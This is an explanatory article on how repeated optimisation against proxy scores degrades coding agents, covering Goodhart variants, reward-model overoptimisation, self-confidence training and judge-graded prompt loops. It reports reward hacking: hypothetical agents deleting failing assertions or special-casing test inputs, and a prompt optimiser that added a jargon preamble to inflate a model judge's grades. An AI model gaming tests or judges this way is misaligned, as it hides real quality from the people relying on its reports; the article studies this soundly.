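# How repeated optimisation degrades evaluation metrics for coding agents

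## What a proxy metric is and why repeated optimisation spoils it

A coding agent is a software system in which a large language model reads a codebase, edits files, runs commands, and uses the results to try again until it submits a change. The scaffold, or harness, consists of the prompts, tools and control code that let the model act on a repository. For many purposes, the scaffold matters as much as the model. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) reviewed 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records and concluded that many apparent model failures begin elsewhere in the system.

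Developers improve coding agents largely by trial and error. In each cycle, or round, they change something, score the result, and keep the change if the score goes up. The change may be to the model's weights, a prompt, a tool, or the code under development, or it may just be a choice among several outputs of the same agent.

The developer wants code that does what the user asked in real use and that somebody can maintain next year. The score in each round is a proxy for this underlying quality, which nobody can measure hundreds of times a day. Developers commonly use something easier to measure, such as the share of tests the code passes, the grade from a model judge (a language model that marks the output of another model or agent), or the program's measured runtime. Each leaves something out. A test suite checks only some of the requirements. A judge's grade depends on how it interprets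 its written rubric as well as on the rubric itself. A runtime figure describes speed only on particular inputs and a particular machine. Whether the agent submitted finished work is also a proxy, and a poor one. Jarmak describes 1,750 attempts at 50 tasks by four models, in which one model submitted work every time but an external check accepted only 44% of it.

An incomplete proxy can still be a good guide. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a single number can rank outputs perfectly for a particular task, however much it leaves out. Optimisation does harm only if the proxy contains an error and the search finds it, and more rounds of optimisation mean more search.

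### Two senses of "sharper"

Output that has been through many rounds can become sharper, and the word covers two separate things.

Concentration, the statistical sense, means that the model puts more of its probability on fewer outputs, so that ten requests for a patch return ten nearly identical patches. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, shows that when training pushes hard on one fixed reward, nearly all the probability ends up on the highest-scoring outputs. That is useful as long as the reward matches what users want. If their needs differ from it, or change later, the model will rarely produce the alternatives that would have served them. Concentration describes how narrowly probability is spread, regardless of whether the outputs are good. If an agent writes a correct patch half the time and a broken one the other half, training that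 moves all the probability to the correct patch increases concentration exactly as much as training that moves it all to the broken one.

Polish here means crisp, confident writing, phrased in the way that earns a high grade whatever its substance. It matters mostly where a model does the grading. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) treats a judge that has come to reward fluency as an already spoiled metric, and uses the rate of false passes to measure how far the judge grades form instead of outcome. A tidy explanation can accompany either a sound patch or one that fails in production, and improving the explanation doesn't change the code.

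### Four ways for a measure to fail

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure loses its value once people optimise it. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975, on British monetary policy, that statistical regularities "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon" them for purposes of control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, split the law into four mechanisms. Their examples involve wind speeds, school tests and cobras; the coding cases that follow are hypothetical.

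Regressional Goodhart is the effect of noise. Selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its error. If a developer tries forty prompts on a benchmark of fifty tasks, and the agent's success on each task varies from run to run, the prompt with the highest score is probably better than average, but luck probably also raised its score.

In the extremal variant, search moves into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Among ordinary versions of a function, the faster one often has the better algorithm. Once the algorithm is about as good as it can be, further speedups have to come from removing bounds checks and error handling, which makes the code more fragile.

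Causal Goodhart occurs when someone tries to improve quality by raising a measure that correlates with it but does not cause it. Well-kept repositories tend to have many tests because careful engineers write both sound code and tests for it. Prompting an agent to add ten tests to every change will produce ten tests, perhaps trivial ones, without making the agent more careful.

The adversarial variant needs another actor with its own goal. If training has rewarded an agent for passing tests and the agent can edit the test files, it may delete a failing assertion or write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected values. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such cases to a story from colonial India, in which the authorities offered a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

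These mechanisms often operate together but need different remedies. For example, running every benchmark task twenty times reduces the role of luck in choosing a prompt, but it doesn't address a deleted assertion. The damage also doesn't depend on bad intent. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) locates the fault in the evaluator rather than in the agents that search against it, and calls the evaluator's distance from true quality the proxy-quality gap.

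### Noise inflates a score without reversing it

The regressional case is simple enough to work through exactly. Let

proxy = quality + error,

where quality and error are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The developer draws 100 candidates and keeps the one with the highest proxy. This procedure is known as best-of-n sampling, here with n = 100.

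The variances add, so the proxy has a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The largest of 100 independent standard normal draws averages about 2.51, so the winner's proxy score averages √2 × 2.51, or about 3.55. Quality and error contribute equally to the proxy, so the winner averages about 1.77 in each. Scoring the same candidate again with new, independent error would therefore give an average of only about 1.77. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, liken this effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid usually overestimates what the item is worth.

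Despite the noise, searching through more candidates still improves the quality of the winner. That quality averages about 1.09 with 10 candidates, 1.77 with 100 and 2.29 with 1,000, and the inflation grows at the same pace. The noise does make the gain smaller, since a developer who could select on quality directly would average about 2.51 with 100 candidates.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. With both means at zero, the expected quality of a candidate whose proxy score is x equals

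x · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

The fraction is always positive, so expected quality always rises with the proxy. Their proof covers normal error and holds approximately for error confined to a narrow range, but it does not cover error with heavier tails. They infer that if quality falls in an experiment while the proxy rises, either the error has a different distribution or one of the other three mechanisms is at work.

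Adding rounds has a similar effect to adding candidates. If each of ten rounds draws ten fresh candidates from an unchanged agent, and the best so far is always kept, the final winner is the best of 100. In practice, each round usually starts from the last winner, so the final winner can differ from the original agent much more than the best of 100 would.

### A rare error can reverse it

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the term overoptimisation only for the regime where a higher proxy score strictly lowers the true reward. Gans gives a small example in which this happens to a model that has only three possible outputs for a request, A, B and C. For a coding agent, A could be a correct patch, B a partial one and C a patch that exploits a hole in the scoring.

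| Output | Probability | Quality | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Gans builds the proxy as 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature on which C scores very highly. The proxy looks excellent on ordinary output, where its correlation with quality, computed from these numbers, is about 0.88. A developer who checked it on 50 ordinary outputs would have a better than one-in-three chance of never seeing C.

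Gans then applies a standard model of reinforcement learning, in which training multiplies each output's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its proxy score. As optimisation pressure increases, all the probability moves to C, and mean quality falls from 0.743 at the start to 0.4 in the limit.

The same reversal occurs under best-of-n selection. The figures in the next table are calculated from Gans's numbers and do not appear in his paper. C wins if it appears at least once in n draws, which has probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. B wins only if every draw is B, which has probability 0.49ⁿ. A wins in all other cases.

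| Candidates (n) | Chance that C wins | Mean quality | Mean proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.743 | 0.552 |
| 2 | 4.0% | 0.808 | 0.587 |
| 4 | 7.8% | 0.844 | 0.613 |
| 10 | 18.3% | 0.808 | 0.624 |
| 20 | 33.2% | 0.734 | 0.627 |
| 100 | 86.7% | 0.466 | 0.637 |

At first, selection raises quality by replacing B with A, and quality peaks at n = 4. After that, there is hardly any B left to remove, and further draws mainly make C more likely to be selected. From n = 19 onwards, the developer would do better to take a single output at random. The proxy score rises throughout, but between n = 4 and n = 100 it gains only 0.024, while quality falls by 0.378.

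In the regressional case, the error was independent of a candidate's quality, so good candidates benefited from luck as much as bad ones. Here the largest error belongs to one particular bad output, and anyone who searches long enough will find it. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the extremal variant, in which the proxy is sound for the outputs the developer examined but wrong for some that only heavy search reaches.

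### The rise-and-fall curve

Gao and colleagues made this curve widely known with an experiment four years ago. They studied reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting enough human labels was too expensive, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained and validated smaller reward models, the proxies, on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. The proxies had from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using best-of-n and reinforcement learning. As optimisation continued, the score from the large "gold" model rose to a peak and then fell.

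To describe the curve they measured how far the optimised model had moved from its starting point. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions, and d is its square root. The gold score then fits

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α sets the initial rate of improvement, and β sets how strongly further optimisation counteracts it. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 and found that it held, which is better evidence than a formula fitted afterwards.

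Larger proxy models had a smaller β, and more training data also helped. Increasing the language model from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters hardly moved the peak. Two sizes are limited evidence, but they don't support the idea that a stronger model must overoptimise sooner. The optimisation method did make a difference. Under best-of-n, the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, because every output still comes from the original model. Under reinforcement learning without a penalty on drift, it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, because each step starts from the result of the previous one.

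They also calculated the effect of retraining the proxy on fresh labels k times during optimisation. Under simplifying assumptions, this raises the final gold score by βd log k. Fresh labels delay the losses that come from moving away from the proxy's training data, but they don't change the regressional part, which is included in α.

The main weakness of the evidence is that the "true" reward was itself a model. The curve shows the scores of small reward models diverging from the score of a larger one of the same family. It does not show whether people would have seen the same decline at the same point, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up cannot capture any mismatch between the labels and what people intend. Later work has not solved this problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning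 formula also fits methods that train directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model, but it used how often GPT-4 preferred the output as a stand-in for true quality.

There are two further reservations about applying these results to coding agents. First, the tasks were general written instructions, which are very different from maintaining a repository. Second, Gao and colleagues explicitly excluded the adversarial variant because their models were not capable enough for adversarial strategies, and they warned that the formulas might break down once models were. An agent that can open and edit its own test files is in a different position from a 2022 model that could only write an answer.

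### Other curves are possible

Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four ways true quality can change as optimisation increases. It can improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or decline from the first step. They also present a theorem that mean quality under best-of-n has at most one turning point. They state it for any bounded measure of quality, which seems too general. Suppose that, ranked from lowest to highest proxy score, the first 50% of outputs are worthless, the next 45% good, the next 4.99% worthless and the top 0.01% good. Mean quality under best-of-n then rises, collapses, and recovers once n is large enough to find the top group. The theorem does hold where quality changes direction only once along the ranking, as in the three-output example. In practice, neither a rise nor a fall in quality is certain to continue as optimisation increases.

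How selection affects true quality depends on where the proxy's errors lie. Wahi demonstrates this with five imaginary outputs whose mean quality is 0.3085 before any selection. One proxy overrates two rare, poor outputs, and best-of-n selection against it raises mean quality to about 0.680 before lowering it towards 0.100. Another proxy overrates the most common output, which is worthless, so selection reduces quality from the start. Wahi also tried a deliberately restricted search, a stand-in for prompt changes within a fixed budget. With the first proxy, quality finished at 0.603 because the search could not concentrate fully on the output with the highest proxy score, whose true quality is only 0.10. With the second, it finished at 0.042. Limiting the search therefore protects against errors on rare outputs but does little about an error on a common one.

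An error in a proxy does no harm if it is the same for every candidate. If a judge gives every patch one point too many, or a timer adds 50 milliseconds to every run, the ranking of candidates is still right, and so is every choice based on it. Such an error can also create a large difference between the proxy and a better measure before optimisation begins. Wahi suggests reporting both the difference and how much it has changed since the starting point, and always giving the two scores separately.

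Some real searches against a fixed score have also found something of value. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) describes the automatic tuning of an agent's harness on ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household in which a checker reports only success or failure. The gains carried over to types of task that the tuning had not used. The surviving rules were to avoid repeating actions that had led nowhere and to verify preconditions before acting. They corrected a recurrent fault in the agent's behaviour rather than exploiting weaknesses in the checker. ALFWorld involves no programming, so the result proves nothing directly about coding agents, but it shows that repeated optimisation against a fixed score does not always end in decline.

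## Training a model on its own confidence

Tests, human labels and timers all bring in information from outside the model. Some training methods use no outside information and reward a model for assigning high probability to its own answers or for giving the same answer repeatedly. These methods appeal to developers because correct answers are expensive to collect, and nobody may know them for the hardest problems. The reward treats how concentrated the model's answers are as a proxy for correctness, so it is a good guide only where the model's most common answers are already right.

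*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) divides these rewards into two families. Certainty-based rewards come from the probabilities the model assigned to the words it wrote, and ensemble-based rewards come from agreement among several attempts at the same question.

Majority voting, an ensemble method, is the easiest to follow. The model answers a question, say, eight times, and the training program treats the most frequent final answer as correct. Attempts that gave that answer get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. An update to the weights then makes the rewarded attempts more probable. The program never checks the majority answer against the right one, so if five of the eight attempts give 12 and the right answer is 15, the update makes 12 more probable.

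He and colleagues work out the size of the push. Training often maximises the reward minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence from the model as it stood before the update. If the majority answer has probability p, the best possible update raises it to

p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

Each round of this training multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), whether or not that answer is correct. With β = 1, a majority answer that starts with a probability of 0.60 rises to 0.80, 0.92 and 0.97 over three rounds. Real updates are smaller than the formula predicts, but they move the probability in the same direction.

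He and colleagues also state a theorem that the probability of the majority answer converges geometrically to 1 if that answer never changes and every update raises its probability. These conditions are slightly too weak, because a probability can rise at every step and still level off below 1. The result follows if every round reaches its best possible update.

### The sharpening formula

Certainty-based rewards have a similar effect. The plainest version rewards an answer with the logarithm of its own probability. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, show that training with this reward and the same kind of penalty has an exact optimum. For a question x and an answer y, it is

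p_α(y|x) = p(y|x)^α / Σ p(y′|x)^α, with α = 1 + 1/β,

where the sum runs over all possible answers y′. The derivation takes one line. The optimum multiplies each answer's probability by exp(reward/β), which here equals p^(1/β), and the product is p^(1 + 1/β).

At α = 1 the model doesn't change. A larger α widens the ratio between any two answers' probabilities, so an answer that was 1.5 times as probable as another becomes 1.5⁴, or about 5, times as probable at α = 4. If each round starts from the last round's model and takes its reward from that model, the exponents multiply, so five rounds at α = 2 have the same effect as one round at α = 32.

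Suppose every question has two possible answers, one of them right. On 70% of questions the right answer has probability 0.6, and on the other 30% it has probability 0.4. If attempts are independent, the formula gives these results:

| α | Right answer, 70% of questions | Right answer, 30% of questions | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.540 | 0.995 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.308 | 0.577 | 0.984 |
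| 4 | 0.835 | 0.165 | 0.634 | 0.929 |
| 8 | 0.962 | 0.038 | 0.685 | 0.779 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.700 |

Here pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. At α = 4 the sharpened model does better than the original with one attempt, 0.634 against 0.540, but slightly worse with two, 0.772 against 0.780. Sharpening adds no information about which answers are right. It makes the model give its most probable answer more often, which raises accuracy on questions where that answer is right and lowers it on the rest. The ceiling of 0.70 is the score the original model would get by majority vote over very many attempts. If the proportions were reversed, so that the right answer was the most probable one on only 30% of questions, sharpening to α = 4 would lower pass@1 from 0.46 to about 0.37.

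With more than two answers, the effect can change direction as α grows. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, give the slope for a single question. If P is the chance of a correct answer under the sharpened distribution, then

dP/dα = P(1 − P) × (mean log-probability of correct answers − mean log-probability of wrong answers),

with both means taken under that same distribution. They sampled answers to 20 mathematics questions at five values of α from 1 to 16. One question did best at 16, another already had a perfect score at 2, and others peaked in between. The best single setting for all 20, α = 2, still left accuracy on average 13 percentage points below what the best setting for each question would have given.

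The formula can also favour a wrong patch, because there are many ways to write a correct one. Suppose a model produces six different correct patches for a bug with probability 0.1 each, and one wrong patch with probability 0.4. The model is right 60% of the time, but at α = 4 this falls to about 2%, because the wrong patch is the most probable single text. A vote that grouped the patches by what they do would pick the correct behaviour. Such votes are easy in mathematics, where a problem usually ends in one number, but He and colleagues note that many other tasks have no comparable rule for counting two answers as the same.

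### Early gains, then collapse

He et al. tested majority voting on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, with about 17,000 mathematics problems. For comparison, they trained the same model on the true answers. They measured accuracy on three sets of competition problems, with 32 attempts per problem. Early in training, the model trained with majority voting matched or beat the one trained on the true answers on all three sets. Later, the voting reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after about four passes through the data.

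Sensible-sounding remedies did little or hastened collapse. A penalty on drift from the original model delayed it by only about 40 steps. Training with 32 attempts per question led to collapse within 180 steps and 16 attempts within 220, while eight or fewer lasted the full pass through the data, even though more attempts should make the vote more reliable. A 4-billion-parameter model also collapsed sooner than the 1.7-billion one. Gao and colleagues had found that the size of the language model hardly moved the peak, but their reward came from a separate, fixed model, whereas here the reward changes with the model being trained.

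He and colleagues argue that all rewards of this kind eventually collapse. One reward they tested is a partial exception. It measures how far each next-word distribution is from uniform, and it neither collapsed nor helped much, however many attempts they used.

Results on individual problems support the amplification account. Researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each of 25 problems, using a certainty-based reward. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial answer, right or wrong. In the other three, the answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

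Other results fit the formula less well. Training on 32 or 128 problems caused no collapse in 600 steps, but training on 512 or more did. With 32 problems, the model also moved only about half as far from its starting point as with 512. In one run, almost all of the 32 majority answers were wrong, yet accuracy on separate competition problems improved. The formula treats each question in isolation, but the same weights are used for every question, so an update that reinforces a wrong answer to one problem may still improve general behaviour, such as following the expected answer format.

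That may also be why training can exceed the ceiling in the worked example. He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by majority vote on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, without showing it the answers. Afterwards a single attempt was right 68.1% of the time, against 50.8% for a vote over 1,024 attempts by the original model. The comparison doesn't establish their conclusion that the trained model can solve a broader range of problems, because the original may have solved the same problems in a minority of its attempts, which a majority vote discards. It does show that training did more than sharpen the model's first answer to each question.

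Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, compared confidence and correctness as rewards more directly. They trained three models with the same reinforcement-learning code and changed only the reward. One version rewarded the log-probability of the answer under the original model, and the other used a check of the final answer. The cells below give pass@1 followed by pass@16, in per cent, on two mathematics tests.

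| Model and test | Original | Confidence, best checkpoint | Confidence, end of training | Correctness, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH-500 | 58.3 / 87.5 | 63.5 / 88.9 | 19.6 / 26.3 | 66.9 / 87.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 38.2 / 76.3 | 40.9 / 79.5 | 1.9 / 2.7 | 51.5 / 76.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 29.5 / 45.6 | 35.4 / 60.0 | 12.0 / 23.3 | 40.9 / 66.7 |

Training on the confidence reward improved all three models at first and then ruined them. The 4B model's training reward rose throughout, so its decline was not caused by a failure to optimise the reward. Stopping at the best checkpoint would have avoided the damage, but finding that checkpoint normally requires a set of questions with known answers, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

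Much of the collapse occurred because short answers score better, as each further word multiplies an answer's probability by a number no greater than 1. Mittal and colleagues confirmed this by computing the reward over a fixed number of words, so that stopping early no longer raised it. Qwen2.5-3B then finished at 60.0% instead of 19.6%. The model still lost variety. Its pass@16 fell from 87.5% before training to 79.6%, although its pass@1 rose slightly. Llama showed the same pattern on MATH-500, with pass@1 up from 38.2% to 44.5% and pass@16 down from 76.3% to 72.4%. These two results come closest to the worked example. The collapse to 19.6% is better described as extremal Goodhart, because the proxy fails in the region of very short answers.

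### Concentration without any reward

A model's predictions can also become more concentrated when nobody rewards it for that. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions, fine-tuned it on its own answers, and repeated this for five rounds. Entropy, which measures how spread out the model's next-word probabilities are, fell by 60% between the first and fifth sets of generated answers, from 0.293 to 0.117 nats.

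Accuracy on 600 separate multiple-choice questions barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%. But on the 20% of questions where the model was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. Someone who let the model act alone only when its confidence was high would therefore have encountered more errors, while seeing almost no change in the overall score.

A model can train on its own output without drifting. When it trains on exact samples from its own distribution, the updates cancel out on average, because the more probable answer appears more often in the data but each appearance changes its probability by less. Sumit and colleagues traced the drift to two ordinary settings that upset this balance.

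The larger effect came from training on every answer twice, which makes the model favour the particular answers it happened to produce. The rest came from top-p sampling, a common setting that keeps only the most probable words at each step, in this case just enough to cover 95% of the probability. When one word has at least 95% by itself, the sampler always chooses it. This happened at 73% of steps in the original model and 90% after five rounds, so a more concentrated model also produces more concentrated training data.

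The standard procedure kept 79.5% of the entropy per round. Switching off top-p sampling raised that to 85.6%, and training on each answer only once raised it to 94.4%. Training on half of the answers twice, which takes the same number of steps, kept only 88.1%, so the benefit doesn't come just from training less. With both changes together, entropy barely moved, from 0.292 nats at the start to 0.296 at the end, though Sumit and colleagues ran that combination only once. In another single run, keeping only the half of the answers with the highest confidence made entropy fall faster than keeping a random half.

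Teams that fine-tune a coding agent on its own patches may use the same two settings, but they usually also discard patches that fail the tests. This experiment had no such filter.

### The dispute over task rewards

If training on confidence mostly amplifies what a model already does, training on correctness might too. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (the RLVR in He and colleagues' title) trains on correctness by having a program check the answer against a known one or run the code. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches models to solve new problems or only makes them more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve.

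Researchers usually test whether training only concentrates probability on solutions the original model could already produce by comparing pass@k at large k. If it does, the original model should catch up with the trained one as the number of attempts grows, and perhaps overtake it. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so the disagreement is about which solutions a model will produce in a realistic number of attempts.

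In principle, a correctness reward should not reduce pass@k on the questions it trains on. In the worked example, it would also raise the probability of the right answers that start at 0.4, and both pass@1 and pass@8 would approach 1. In practice, pass@k can still fall. If a right answer is so rare that it never appears among the training attempts, it receives no reward, and its probability shrinks as other answers gain. Training can also make the model concentrate probability on its most probable answer to new questions, which lowers pass@k when that answer is wrong.

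Tomihari and Sato cite differing findings on whether models trained with verifiable rewards still beat the original model when given many attempts. Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that the trained models often do better with few attempts but can fall behind with many. Liu and colleagues found in the same year that sufficiently long training kept the trained model ahead over a broad range of numbers of attempts.

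*What Broke & Why* (2026) supports the concentration view with results from Qwen3-14B. Training raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and pass@4 to pass@16 by about 4.8 points, but lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. The paper concludes that the trained model solves essentially no problems that the original could not. The drop in pass@64 is weak evidence for this, because the two scores equal 20/30 and 19/30. If the test had 30 problems, like an AIME benchmark, they would differ by only one problem.

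The results from Mittal and colleagues are mixed on whether the correctness reward teaches a model new abilities. On MATH-500 it raised Qwen2.5-3B's pass@1 by 8.6 points and its pass@16 by only 0.4, roughly what one would expect if the model had mainly become more reliable. On AIME 2024, a harder test, it raised Qwen3-4B's pass@16 from 45.6% to 66.7%, which could reflect new ability. But the confidence reward, which uses no information about correctness, also raised pass@16, to 60.0%, when training was stopped at the best checkpoint. A rise at k = 16 is thus weak evidence that a model has learned to solve new kinds of problem. It may have happened because shorter solutions finished within the length limit more often.

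The strongest claim that training adds new ability comes from a study of agents that use tools. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai and Shao (2026) varied both the number of attempts and the number of rounds of interaction allowed in each. The trained agent's lead over the original model grew as attempts increased, whereas the concentration view predicts that it would shrink. They suggest that an agent can learn to combine several steps into a strategy that the original model would almost never produce by chance. Coding agents also work in many steps, so this result is more relevant to them than one from single-answer mathematics, but the study didn't test software repair.

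### What is known about coding agents

There is little evidence of this kind for coding agents. The most direct comparison comes from *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which trained an agent on 230 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, and evaluated it on the other 270. Supervised fine-tuning on selected repair attempts raised pass@1 from 31.9% to 35.2%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 43.0%. Pass@8 rose from 46.7% to 51.1% and then to 60.7%, which means that eight attempts solved about 164 issues after training, compared with 126 before.

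Variety did not shrink in this case, at least up to eight attempts, but the training encouraged it. The fine-tuning gave extra weight to attempts that explored new places in the code, and after it the agent tried an average of 1.98 distinct locations per issue instead of 1.41. The reinforcement reward also included terms for diversity, so the result doesn't show whether a reward for correctness alone would have kept as much variety.

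Two limitations affect how this result compares with the mathematics. Mohsin and colleagues had already studied all 270 issues while developing their method, although they did not train on them. Eight attempts are also too few to show what the original model could solve with many more. An issue that it solves once in 50 attempts has only about a 15% chance of being solved in eight, so some of the apparently new ability could be ability the original model already had but rarely showed.

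Other reports on coding agents mostly give results for a single attempt. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that reached 39.0% pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified after more than 100 iterations of reinforcement learning, but that score can't distinguish new ability from concentration. *Agent-RLVR* (2025) reports a rise from 9.4% to 22.4%. It also compares two agents over several attempts, and the lead of the agent that received guidance during training grew as attempts increased. Both agents had been trained with reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show how well the original model would have done with the same number of attempts.

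## Prompts tuned to please a model that grades

Unlike the confidence rewards, a grade from a separate model brings in outside information. Its weakness is that it can reward polish.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running loops in which one model rewrote an agent's prompt and another graded the agent's output. The loops used ten suites of test cases, nine on legal and commercial documents and one on code quality.

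This is a field report by one author on internal systems that outsiders can't inspect. All the models came from a single proprietary family, and each pass rate comes from a single run. Re-running an unchanged suite usually changed the result by at most one case, but seven of the ten suites had fewer than 20 cases, so one case in those suites was worth more than five percentage points.

### The loop and its acceptance rule

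An orchestrator, the only component with tools, runs the agent on the test cases and records the results. A model called the Critic reads the failed cases and diagnoses the cause. Another model, the Optimizer, drafts a patch, a small set of edits to the agent's prompt. Fixed program checks normally reject the patch if it adds more than one worked example, edits more than two instructions, tells the agent to read files or run commands, or changes the required output format. A patch that passes goes to the Teacher, a model that judges whether the new text is general, concise and workable.

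Let S be the current prompt and p the patch. M(p) is 1 if the patch passes every program check, T(p) is 1 if the Teacher approves it, and R is the pass rate on the training cases. The orchestrator applies the patch only if

M(p) = 1 and T(p) = 1,

and keeps it only if

R(S with p) ≥ R(S).

After a rejection, the Optimizer may revise its draft up to three times. The loop stops when three rounds in a row bring no improvement. Nearly all the computing goes into evaluation. In the one run with complete usage records, drafting and reviewing the patch took about 15 thousand tokens (the word fragments that models process), and running the evaluation took about 45 million.

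Wahi's main recommendation is to treat the judge's output as advice and base decisions on mechanical checks. The rule follows this recommendation for the text of a patch, because the Teacher can't overrule a program check. It follows it much less for the decision to keep the patch, because R depends on a model judge in all nine document suites. A patch that exploits the judge raises R and easily meets the second condition.

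The Teacher's approval poorly predicted a patch's effect. Over about fifty rounds, six patches passed both the program checks and the Teacher but then lowered the pass rate, in one suite from 88.9% to 33.3%, and the orchestrator reversed them. Wahi also notes that the Optimizer retains the Teacher's objections while it revises, so a third draft may be a better patch or may only be more likely to get the Teacher's approval.

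### Reasoning scores that rose on vocabulary alone

The central incident happened in document review. Each case in the compliance suites is a contract clause, and a human reviewer has recorded whether it breaks policy, which passage is at fault and why. The agent gets a separate mark for each of these. A program can check the decision and the passage, but a model judge has to compare the agent's explanation with the reviewer's.

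That judge gave heavy weight to certain standard terms. The optimiser changed the agent's prompt so that every explanation opened with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects did not change. Nothing in the earlier patches had suggested that the judge favoured these terms. The search found this preference because adding the terms was an easier way to raise the score than finding defects more accurately.

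The starting score may have been too low. In another case, the agent and the reviewer both flagged a revenue target in a services agreement as invalid. The agent said the contractor could not control the outcome, while the reviewer said the clause belonged in a different type of contract. The judge failed the agent because a standard phrase was missing. If many of the early failures were like this one, the preamble partly corrected an unfairly low score. It still made the score less useful, because the same words could get the judge to pass a wrong explanation.

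The two percentages probably don't cover the same cases either. No compliance suite has more than 19 cases, so if the figures come from one of them, 23.1% must be 3 of 13, and 80.0% must be 4 of 5, 8 of 10 or 12 of 15. Part of the rise may therefore come from the judge grading a different set of explanations.

The proxy rose while quality stayed level, which Wahi's follow-up paper treats as evidence of exploitation but not as a full rise-and-fall curve. Wahi also explains why fresh test cases might have missed the problem. New inputs marked by the same judge can reveal that a prompt has memorised old cases, but a shortcut that works on every input will raise the training and held-out scores together. The loop warns of overfitting only when the training score rises and the held-out score does not, so a preamble that raised the judge's scores on every input would not have triggered the warning.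 The separate measure of defect finding did expose the problem.

Other prompt optimisers show similar behaviour. Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026), in *PrefPO*, tested two of them on 148 difficult requests from an instruction-following benchmark. TextGrad has a model criticise an output and rewrite the prompt based on that criticism. PrefPO has a model compare the outputs of two prompts and rewrites the prompt that lost. Both could tighten the request, for example by turning "at least 50" sentences into "exactly 65", or by banning words that the user had allowed. A separate model judge flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts and 37% of PrefPO's as gaming the criteria.

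These rates are uncertain because the judge also flagged 12.8% of the original, untouched requests. It is also debatable whether every flagged change should count, since 65 sentences do satisfy a request for at least 50. But the user still gets a narrower response than the request allowed, and the pass rate doesn't measure that loss. When Singhal and colleagues told PrefPO to make minimal changes, the flagged share fell to 31%, but the share of requests that passed on all 20 attempts also fell, from 82.4% to 75.7%.

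### A reward for sounding like a lawyer

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, built a preference for polish into the reward on purpose. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, by reinforcement learning on 476 yes-or-no legal questions. A formula did the grading:

reward = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal jargon + 0.3 × length.

The score measures each feature in standard deviations from the original model's average, capped at three in either direction. Correctness adds nothing to the score, so a bare "Answer: Yes" would score about −1.1 even when it was right.

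During training, the reward rose from about −0.5 to +1.7. A separate score, which gave +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, stayed near zero. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mostly because the share of questions the model answered in the required form fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. In one example, the model gave a correct two-word answer before training and a confident 203-word explanation with no answer afterwards.

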